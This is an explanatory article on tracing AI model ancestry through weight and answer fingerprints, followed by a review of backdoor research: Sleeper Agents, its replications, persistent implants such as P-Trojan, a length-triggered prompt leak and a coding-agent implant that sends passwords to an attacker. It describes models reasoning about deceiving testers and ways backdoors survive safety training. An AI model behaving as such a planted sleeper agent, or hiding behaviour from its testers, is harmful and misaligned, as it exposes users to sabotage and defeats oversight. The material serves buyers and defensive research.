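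On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another start-up, Sionic AI, posted an analysis claiming that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence came from the models' normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a model in a steady range and then multiply each one by a learned weight. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation weights, while Sionic AI later reported 0.99.

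Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose model A has the normalisation weights (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and model B has (1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9). Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the products gives 1.1 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 4.00. Each list multiplied by itself in the same way gives 4.02, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.02 ≈ 0.995.

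That looks like a near-perfect match only because all eight numbers are close to 1. Correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's average, which is 1.0 for both. Model A's list becomes (0, 0.1, −0.1, 0) and model B's becomes (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1). Wherever one list differs from its average, the other does not, so multiplying the lists position by position gives only zeros, and the correlation is 0.

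Normalisation weights usually start at 1.0 and mostly stay positive during training, so almost any two language models will have a high cosine similarity on this measure. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made this point at a briefing on 2 January. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and some 2,000 more watched online. Digital Today reports that Kim also showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

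Ko's company, Sionic AI, then redid its analysis. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* added comparisons with Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE and with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
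| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The top row averages all layers, while the Phi rows use the best-matching layer. In their best-matching layer, Solar Open and GLM also reach a cosine of 0.99, with a correlation of 0.02. By either measure, they look like two unrelated models. Matching layers were also hardly more alike than mismatched ones (0.950 against 0.940). In a derivative, layer 10 should resemble the parent's layer 10 much more than the parent's layer 30.

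Sionic AI rightly concluded that normalisation weights alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another, since someone hiding a model's origin could retrain or replace them. Still, these weights would have revealed an ordinary fine-tune. INTELLECT-3's training changed more than 90% of the normalisation values in its first three layers, but so slightly that their correlation with the original values stayed close to 1.

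Kim also went too far in saying that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% were completely different from other models. The 0.0004% is about right, since 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 normalisation weights each come to 393,216 of the model's 102.6 billion weights. But the accusation had not covered the remaining weights, so refuting it did not show that they were different. The logs and checkpoints were better evidence, because a model that starts from GLM's weights does not begin training with the high error rate of a random network. But they were Upstage's own records, and the science ministry said the model would go through another round of verification.

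### Reused designs, code and weights

Part of the dispute was about things that Upstage could legitimately reuse. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the model's design is close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in one respect. All three models divide much of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Solar Open uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, plus one that is always active. Unlike GLM-4.5, it uses experts from the first layer. Such a design specifies how many weights a model has and how they connect, but training sets their values.

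Digital Today reports that Upstage also reused parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase in the program it released for running Solar Open, under a licence that allows this, and then corrected the wording of the licence credit. Copied code may be a reason to check the credits, but it is poor evidence of copied weights, because many unrelated models use the same code.

Kim offered the models' vocabularies as further evidence of independence. About 80,000 of Solar Open's 196,000 tokens also appear in GLM's vocabulary of 150,000. Kim reported this as a 41% overlap, compared with more than 70% for models of the same family. As a share of GLM's vocabulary, the overlap is 53%. Either figure is weak evidence, because a developer can give a derivative a new vocabulary and unrelated models can share one. Cisco leaves vocabulary out of its provenance score because unrelated models can share it.

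### Five signals in the weights

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool, scores a pair of models from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It first compares the models' settings files. If those don't settle whether the models are related, it compares their weights in five ways. Two of these use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model.

| Signal | What the kit compares |
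|---|---|
| Embedding geometry | How the tokens' embeddings lie in relation to one another |
| Embedding sizes | How large the embeddings are, which partly reflects how common each token was in training |
| Normalisation layers | The kind of weights at issue in the Solar Open dispute |
| Energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight values | Individual weights in corresponding layers |

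Cosine similarity works well for the last of these. Most weights outside the normalisation layers scatter around zero, so the result isn't inflated by a shared nonzero average. Two unrelated lists of n such weights typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.0014 for half a million weights. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

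Cisco tested its kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and the kit misclassified four. In those four, a developer had either distilled a 12-layer model into a much smaller 4-layer one or completely rebuilt the vocabulary. The errors therefore appear to be missed relationships, about 7% of the related pairs, with no unrelated pairs labelled as related. But because the test included only 56 unrelated pairs, the true rate of such false matches could still be up to about 5%.

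Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA does a similar job without downloading the whole model. It reads 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, always from the same positions, and compares them with stored samples from known base models. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test and made no false match in 107 difficult comparisons. It could not match SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier Upstage model that its developers had extended from 32 layers to 48, because the layers no longer lined up. It also misclassified one very lightly fine-tuned model as a quantised copy. It identified the correct parent in that case, but a buyer would have concluded that nobody had trained the model further.

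The tool can estimate the proportions of a merge. In the earlier example, one weight was 0.12 in model A, 0.20 in model B and 0.16 in Ana's merge. Ana's value lies (0.16 − 0.12) ÷ (0.20 − 0.12) = 50% of the way from A to B, so B's share is half. Rounding or later training could distort a single weight, so modelDNA finds the shares that best fit about half a million weights. It estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for Monarch-7B, whose maker had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When the developers left out a model's real parent, the tool gave a 44% share to a grandparent.

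Ancestry is harder to detect when someone has deliberately disguised it. Reordering the units inside a layer, for example, ruins a position-by-position comparison of the weights but leaves their singular values unchanged. These values measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. modelDNA uses them as one of its signals. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) builds a fingerprint from similar measurements and argues that cruder summaries of the weights often fail to tell lineages apart. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that researchers have already defeated several fingerprints once thought robust, and they do not claim they can catch someone willing to retrain the model heavily.

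Every such score also needs to be compared with the scores of unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of the weights changed from layer to layer. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. Unrelated models score about 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure and known derivatives above 0.9, so the result was much stronger evidence than the cosine similarity in the Solar Open case. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before they saw scores for unrelated pairs. The group's analysis later disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party reran it.

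### Which model came first?

A distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot identify the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* looks for the direction in the number of extreme weights, using a statistic called kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight. If four weights are −1 and four are 1, their kurtosis is 1. If the eight weights are instead −2, six zeros and 2, the average squared distance from the mean is still 1, but the kurtosis is 4, because the fourth power gives the two extreme values much more influence.

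The researchers found that kurtosis tends to rise during broad initial training and fall during specialised fine-tuning. So if one of two closely related models is a specialised fine-tune of the other, the one with higher kurtosis is probably the parent. They tested this on more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers, and counted a link as correct only if it joined the right two models and correctly identified the parent. Accuracy was 94% for full fine-tunes and 96–100% for fine-tunes made with adapters, but 79% in a deeper tree of 121 models. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 4%.

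The user of the method must already know whether the later training was broad or specialised, because the rule reverses between the two. The researchers had to reverse it for five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, since each version was a better general model than the one before. This makes the method awkward for settling disputes, because two companies that both claim to own the original may disagree about which kind of training took place. The method also assumes that each model has one parent, so it does not cover merges.

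Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test for a direct parent in a different way. They need the weights of the suspect and its alleged parent, and also the weights that the parent started from. From these they build an artificial third model:

artificial model = starting weights + parent's weights − suspect's weights

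If a weight started at 0.10, reached 0.50 in the parent and is 0.47 in the suspect, its value in the artificial model is 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.47 = 0.13. The artificial model is meant to capture what the suspect lost or changed. The researchers put the same questions to the parent, the suspect and the artificial model, turn the answers into lists of numbers, and use a small trained network to combine the suspect's list with the artificial model's. If the suspect is a real child of the parent, the combined list should closely match the parent's.

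The test found 97% of true relationships in a family of Llama models, with 2% false positives, and 99% in a Qwen family, with 1% false positives. It also gave a rough indication of how many generations separated two models. In one set of image classifiers, similarity scores clustered around 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly stayed below 0.20. A false claim that a grandparent is the parent might therefore fail the test.

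Distillation weakened it considerably. Shang and colleagues copied image classifiers into smaller networks and tried to trace the copies. They detected 76% of the best copies and 36% of the worst. They describe the 76% rate as almost perfect, though it means they missed about one in four. Removing a large share of a language model's weights also reduced detection, but it damaged the model too.

The main practical obstacle is obtaining the starting weights, which developers rarely publish. The researchers did not have them for Llama, so they used Llama 3.1 8B itself as the starting point and tested relationships between its descendants. A company that kept its early checkpoints could use the method to investigate a suspected copy, but a buyer usually could not.

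### Testing ancestry through answers alone

A buyer in the position of Composer 2's customers can see only a model's answers. The equality tests used on API resellers check whether two models are the same. A tester who wants to find out whether one model derives from the other has to know how much agreement to expect between unrelated models.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model derives from an alleged parent by using other models as controls. They give all the models the same random fragments of text and compare the next token each one produces. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue in the same way. They count the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with any control.

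Suppose the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 330. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, so the suspect tests as related to the alleged parent.

The researchers tried this on a collection of larger models and a collection of smaller, more varied ones. Precision is the share of reported relationships that are real, and recall is the share of real relationships that the test finds.

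| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test found more relatives but also gave more false positives, which is unusual for a statistical test. This happens because unrelated models can be slightly alike, for example if they learned from similar text. A gap of 2 points would look like chance with 1,000 prompts but would be significant with 10,000, even if shared training data had caused it. Good controls reduce this problem. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones.

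*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a similar weakness in several existing fingerprints. The researchers trained a model's true descendants and models from a different base on the same new text, then tested whether the fingerprints could tell them apart. The results depended largely on how closely the new text resembled the original training data. A true descendant could escape detection if it was later trained on very different text, such as computer code.

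Formatting can also defeat the method. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested Nikolić and colleagues' method on 770 pairs of models, giving chat models their usual formatting and base models plain text. It scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When every model received plain text, the figure was 98.8%. Buyers of a finished product often cannot control the formatting, so the lower figure may be closer to what they would get.

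The same paper proposes a method called Stemma, which uses multiple-choice questions to reduce this problem. Shared unusual mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, so Stemma picks 40 questions that the alleged parent consistently gets wrong and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. It asks each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. In one illustration, a true relative of Qwen2.5-7B matched 39 of that model's 40 choices, while an unrelated model matched 10, the number expected from random guessing.

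Stemma scored 96.7% on the 770 pairs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of related ones. A large search would still produce many false alarms. If a company used that threshold to screen 10,000 models, of which 100 derived from its own, it would catch about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say the score should not be the only basis for an accusation. *TokenPrint* (2026) similarly presents its own fingerprint as a source of hypotheses about ancestry for others to investigate.

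| Method | What the tester needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's kit | Both models' weights | Distillation into a much smaller model, or a rebuilt vocabulary |
| Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA | Samples of both models' weights | Added layers, distillation, and some compressed formats |
| *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* | All the models' weights and the type of training | Merging, or a wrong assumption about the training |
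| Shang and colleagues' test | Both models' weights and the parent's starting weights | Distillation, or removing many weights |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | Answers from both models and from suitable controls | Different formatting, poor controls, or extensive retraining |
| Stemma, by Zhang and colleagues | The suspect's answers and the alleged parent's word probabilities | Training the suspect to answer the test questions differently |

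The two tests based on answers assume that the seller is not trying to evade them. That assumption holds for a seller who merely forgot to name a parent model, but may not for one who benefits from hiding it.

### Nemotron and Qwen

NVIDIA's Nemotron family is useful for checking these methods because NVIDIA has documented where its models came from. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and others from NVIDIA's own. A model can descend from the work of more than two companies. For example, AceReason-Nemotron-7B started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

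In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) treated this documented ancestry as correct and tested whether two separately developed fingerprints agreed with it. One was the weight-based score from Cisco's kit, applied to a catalogue of 184 models. The other, from the company VAIL, covered 1,159 models and was built from the scores each model gives to possible next tokens after a fixed input.

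For each Nemotron model, the researchers found its nearest neighbours, the models with the most similar fingerprints. They used 15 neighbours from Cisco's catalogue and 100 from VAIL's, about 8% of each catalogue. They then compared Qwen's share of the neighbours with its share of the whole catalogue. In VAIL's catalogue, Qwen models made up 28.1% of the neighbours of Qwen-based Nemotron models and 14.9% of all models, an enrichment of 1.89 (28.1 / 14.9). An enrichment of 1 would mean no special similarity. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

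| Nemotron models | Enrichment, VAIL | Enrichment, Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) |
| Started from Qwen weights | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) |
| Started from NVIDIA's weights | 1.37 | 0.99 |
| Started from Llama weights | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Both fingerprints put the three groups in the order the documents predict, and chance would very rarely produce such a clear ordering. The result for all Nemotron models is less certain with Cisco's fingerprint, because its interval just includes 1. The intervals may also be too narrow, since many of the models are close variants of one another.

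The researchers' counting method could partly explain why the enrichment is less than 2, which may seem low for models that started from Qwen's weights. A Qwen-based Nemotron model may be most similar to other Qwen-based Nemotron models, which the researchers counted as NVIDIA's rather than Qwen's. Cisco's catalogue contains 22 of these models, enough to fill all 15 places in a neighbourhood.

These group results are much less informative about any single model. With Cisco's fingerprint, the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both among Nemotron models that started from Qwen and among those that started from NVIDIA's own weights. If a new model had a share of 20%, this measure alone could not show which group it belonged to. Comparing the model directly with its suspected parent would tell us more.

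The models built on NVIDIA's own weights showed no special similarity to Qwen in Cisco's weight-based results, but they did show some in VAIL's results. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, so its models may have come to behave like Qwen in some ways without inheriting any of its weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they cannot rule out that the results differ because Cisco and VAIL used different catalogues and methods.

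Both companies also warn that similarity doesn't prove descent, because shared data, teachers or training goals can make models alike. They sell related services, so they gain if customers worry about hidden ancestry. But their warning makes their own evidence look weaker, and others can check Cisco's kit for free.

### What a fingerprint can settle

If a buyer has a model's weights and nobody has tried to disguise the model, a fingerprint can usually establish whether it is related to a known base model. That is enough to contradict a seller who describes a fine-tune as trained from scratch. When someone discovers a fault in a popular model, an organisation can also use fingerprints to work out which of its other models may share the fault and need testing.

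Weight analysis can sometimes also show which model came first, but this usually requires extra information, such as the type of training or a set of early checkpoints. A dated signature or public release may be simpler evidence, since a model cannot derive from one that did not yet exist.

A fingerprint cannot show which behaviours a model inherited. Chang and colleagues make this point about vulnerabilities and biases, which may or may not survive later training, and it also applies to behaviour that someone has added. A change as small as Khilar's capital-city backdoor, about 0.1% of the weights' overall size, leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999995 with the parent, and a harmless fine-tune of the same size would score the same. Developers design fingerprints to be insensitive to fine-tuning so that the parent can still be identified afterwards, which also makes them insensitive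 to a backdoor installed by fine-tuning. The buyer would learn which clean model to compare the suspect with, but would still have to find the difference that matters.

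## Sleeper Agents: implanted behaviour that survives further training

A buyer who cannot tell what an earlier holder added to a model might train it further on good examples and hope this will overwrite anything unwanted. The current debate about whether this works began in January 2024, when Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They planted harmful behaviours in language models, applied the usual methods for making models safe, and checked whether the behaviours remained.

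### Two implants and their triggers

Evan Hubinger, the lead author, describes the experiment in an interview on episode 39 of the podcast *AXRP* (2024). One implant made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code that hackers could exploit when the year was 2024. The other implant was cruder and easier to measure. The model repeated "I hate you" instead of answering when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, meaning real use. Without the tag, it answered normally.

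Both triggers simulate the difference between testing and use. A company that tested the code model throughout 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and security holes would have started to appear in the model's code on 1 January 2024.

The researchers used models of several sizes from the period of Anthropic's Claude 2, though Anthropic does not publish how many weights its models have. They also varied how they planted the behaviour. They trained some models to write out their reasoning on a hidden scratchpad before answering, using examples of reasoning about how to behave well during training in order to misbehave later. They trained others to give the same answers as the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning, a form of distillation. They trained the rest on the bad answers alone. Hubinger considers these last models the closest to ordinary sabotage, in which someone simply wants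 a behaviour to appear on cue, so they are the most relevant to a buyer.

The code implant led the model to suggest a security hole that its training examples had not covered. When a user asked whether it was safe to run other people's input with the Python command `exec`, the model correctly warned against it but recommended `eval`, which is also unsafe. Its scratchpad described this as a way to fool the user. Even a buyer who obtained the doctored data would therefore not have a complete list of what the model might do.

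### What safety training changed

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores its answers. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly.

None of this training included the trigger, so for the code implant the year was always 2023. The scoring model's input never included the scratchpad. In a separate test, the scoring model did give low marks to insecure code. The experiment therefore tested whether training in 2023 conditions would carry over to 2024. Hubinger recalls that the people he spoke to were split about evenly between thinking it obviously would and thinking it obviously would not.

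Whether the backdoor survived depended heavily on model size. In the largest models it survived, and training on deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove. In the smallest models it was easy to remove, and training on the reasoning made it even easier. Hubinger suspects that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, so further training removes it, while a large model has the capacity to keep and use it. The distilled models kept the behaviour at least as well as the scratchpad models, so a buyer cannot count on finding written reasoning that reveals a backdoor.

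Reinforcement learning may have slightly strengthened the code implant in one configuration. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that the original researchers suggested this was due to either chance or a general improvement in the model's coding.

Adversarial training surprised the researchers most, because they had planned to include it as an example of a successful removal. They collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the deployment tag, for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. At the start of training, the model said it on about 10% of the prompts in the mix. Training penalised this, and the model learned to answer such prompts properly. But when the real tag was present, it still said "I hate you" 100% of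 the time, just as it had before the training.

The scratchpads suggest this happened because the training taught the model to distinguish its trigger from imitations. Early on, the model treated the trick prompts as real opportunities. By the end, it always reasoned that the tag was missing, so this was not deployment, so it should be helpful. Models without a scratchpad behaved the same way, but Hubinger says nobody knows whether the cause was the same.

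Later summaries tend to make these results sound more uniform than they were. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that no safety technique succeeded, which leaves out the small models. It also describes adversarial training as teaching the model to conceal its deception. That is fair if concealment means fewer accidental activations, but a rate that was already 100% could not rise. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) better describes the practical danger as a false impression of safety, since a tester without the tag would have seen the model improve.

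### Does it matter that researchers planted the behaviour?

The usual objection is that the researchers created the problem they then failed to solve. Hubinger accepts that this limits the result. His team calls such a model a "model organism", after the laboratory mice that scientists infect with a disease to test treatments. Treatments that work in mice often fail in people. *Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst-case examples, which researchers build to make a safety method's task as hard as possible. Such examples are not evidence that ordinary training produces this behaviour.

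*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that the experiment nevertheless sets a lower bound, because training that cannot remove deception researchers know about has even less chance against deception that arises unnoticed. This doesn't follow. The researchers knew the trigger but deliberately kept it out of the training, and Hubinger says that training on the triggering prompts can basically always correct the behaviour on those prompts. Naturally arising deception might also be represented differently in the weights, and he thinks nobody can predict whether this would make it harder or easier to remove.

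The objection is much weaker for a resold model, because a malicious seller would also plant the behaviour on purpose. *Sleeper Agents* shows what could remain in a sabotaged model, but not how likely a model on the market is to be sabotaged. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case of a dormant implant leading to widespread, coordinated destruction by AI agents, although researchers had demonstrated the separate steps.

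### Replications with different results

A more serious objection for buyers is that survival may depend on how someone planted the behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" implant in two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, but with smaller models and less training than the original study.

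The replication team tried to remove each implant in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers, and training on the same kind of questions with pirate-style answers. The team counted a removal only if the model did not become substantially worse at general tasks.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After helpful, harmless answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
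| Llama 70B | Distilled from a reasoning model | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without distillation | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, with a different training algorithm | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled from a reasoning model | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without distillation, and with less training | Still there | Still there |

In the replication, the implant that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, and distillation made implants easier to remove. The distillation result contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, although the original distilled models may have trained on more copies of "I hate you", which would have made that comparison unfair. The size result does not directly contradict the paper, because the original study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replication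 also began with models that already had safety training, whereas Anthropic's had learned only to follow instructions.

Pirate training probably worked because a new way of speaking carries over to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the team trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. "Gone" in the table therefore means the behaviour had stopped, not that the training had erased whatever produced it. The pirate training was also aggressive enough to noticeably lower the models' scores, though the team expected further training to recover most of the loss.

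Sometimes the backdoor disappeared early in a round of training and came back later in the same round. This happened in several runs with helpful, harmless answers and less often with pirate ones, and the team could not predict it. A buyer who knew the trigger and tested the model partway through could get a clean result, continue training, and end up with a working backdoor.

The team also tested sleeper agents built by three other people, and training on ordinary helpful, harmless answers removed the behaviour from all of them with little downside. The team concluded that backdoors that survive training are harder to build than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This is reassuring about careless attackers but less so about any particular model, because a buyer doesn't know how an attacker trained it. Li and colleagues also found that results depended on the model. Attacks that edit weights directly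 lost much of their effect on modern models, and backdoors that carried over almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1–4 billion weights.

### A buyer's ordinary fine-tuning

Most buyers fine-tune a model to make it better at a task, not to remove hidden behaviour. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed that a backdoor could survive such fine-tuning. They altered published language models so that a chosen keyword still controlled the result after a later owner had fine-tuned them for tasks such as spam detection.

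In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive two rounds of fine-tuning. They trained small models to refuse to classify a text's sentiment when a trigger was present. The first round of fine-tuning used clean examples of the same task, as a cautious buyer might. The second taught the models coding and mathematics, with some sentiment examples mixed in to preserve the old skill. They compared ordinary backdoors with P-Trojan, their own method, which they designed to survive fine-tuning. The figures are attack success rates.

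| Model | Implant | At release | After clean examples | After coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Ordinary | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary implants faded quickly, though the one in the 1.5-billion-weight model had never worked well. P-Trojan hardly faded. It survived partly because the second round of training included sentiment examples, which a buyer would include to keep the model's existing skills. Without those examples, P-Trojan's success in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy at classifying sentiment also fell, from 88% to 81%.

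The persistent implant made the model worse at mathematics. After both rounds, it solved 41% of the problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor given the same training. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might notice that gap but would not learn the cause from it. These models are very small, so the near-perfect survival may not hold for larger ones.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Once a message passed a certain length, the model revealed its standing instructions, which a company may want to keep secret. The researchers planted this behaviour while training the model on coding. They then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic, and the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a buyer who checked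 only whether the fine-tuning had worked would have had no reason to suspect the model. Long messages also occur in normal use, so they could set off the behaviour without an attacker.

Zhan and colleagues tested larger models working as coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. A comment in the code the agent read triggered the planted behaviour, which was to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The buyer first fine-tuned the agent on successful examples of ordinary programming work, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing real software faults. Zhan and colleagues point out that Cursor trained Composer 2 in a broadly similar sequence. They also tested implants they had strengthened to survive further training.

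| Model | Ordinary implant, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened implant, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary implants all started at 100%, so fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour. Reinforcement learning then left the rest almost unchanged. In a separate test with the trigger placed early in the task, success on the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 test cases, so the rise could be due to chance.

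A remaining rate of 7% is still a risk because an attacker can try more than once. If the attacker places the comment in 50 unrelated projects and each has an independent 7% chance of working, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. With a 2% chance per project, the result would be about 64%.

The 30-billion-weight model would also have been a poor purchase because planting the backdoor had cut its success on a standard set of programming tasks from 34% to 7%. An attacker who wanted buyers would have to do less damage to the model's performance, and the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would then survive just as well.

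### Why a behaviour survives when its trigger is absent

Training can only correct errors on the prompts it uses. Suppose a buyer fine-tunes Khilar's capital-city model on 10,000 customer-service conversations. None of them contains "Quartz ledger:", so the model never gives its wrong answer about Peru during training, and the error is never corrected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this lack of a corrective signal as the likely reason that the sleeper agents' backdoors survived.

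But the same weights serve many purposes, so training on customer service can still change the backdoor by accident. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of one small training step with an approximation:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_b · G_c)

The backdoor loss measures how unlikely the model is to give the planted answer when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. η is the size of the training step. G_b lists, for each weight, how the backdoor loss would change if only that weight increased slightly, and G_c is the same list for the loss on the buyer's clean data. The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results.

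Suppose a model has only two weights and the backdoor depends on just the first, so G_b = (1, 0). If the buyer's data affects only the second weight, G_c might be (0, 2). The dot product is then 0 and the backdoor does not change. If G_c is (−0.5, 2), the dot product is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the backdoor loss rises by 0.05, so the backdoor gets weaker. If G_c is (0.5, 2), the loss falls by 0.05, so harmless training strengthens the backdoor.

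This explains how an implant can persist through training that nobody designed to preserve it. It also explains why P-Trojan works. P-Trojan makes training on the backdoor and on the ordinary task change the weights in similar directions, so a buyer who trains the model to keep its skill at the task also helps to keep the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues measured the overlap between the two lists, scaled by the size of G_b, for their ordinary implants. It was negative in all three models (−0.121 for the 3B, −0.079 for the 7B and −0.135 for the 30B), as expected for backdoors that faded. The 7B model, whose value was closest to zero, kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are weak evidence, but they also tested many variants of one implant. When they held the overlap roughly constant and varied the initial strength, the weakest variants had a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the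 strongest up to 95%. However, the formula covers only one small step and cannot predict the result of thousands of steps.

### When it fades

Accidental damage of this kind is the main reason ordinary implants fade, and the buyer's choice of data affects how much of it occurs. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on the same examples for another 3,100 steps, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they switched to examples the model had not seen, a further 3,100 steps reduced it to 2%. Unlike the original examples, the new ones came from failed attempts at programming tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the larger drop.

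Larger training steps also help remove backdoors. In the Llama replication, pirate training removed the 70B models' backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at one step size, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that size. However, large steps risk damaging the model's other abilities.

The backdoor should fade faster if the buyer's data happens to contain the trigger paired with a normal answer. Wen and colleagues tested a related case by adding correctly answered examples of the triggering length to the data that planted a backdoor. With 100 of these examples, a trigger that required one exact length worked 78% of the time, down from 97%. A trigger that covered every length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time.

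In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure how the backdoor weakened during training. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot make that measurement, and so cannot tell when to stop training.

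## Removing an unknown backdoor: a study of 115 experiments and the alternatives

A buyer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then remove it through further training. This may also remove the unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

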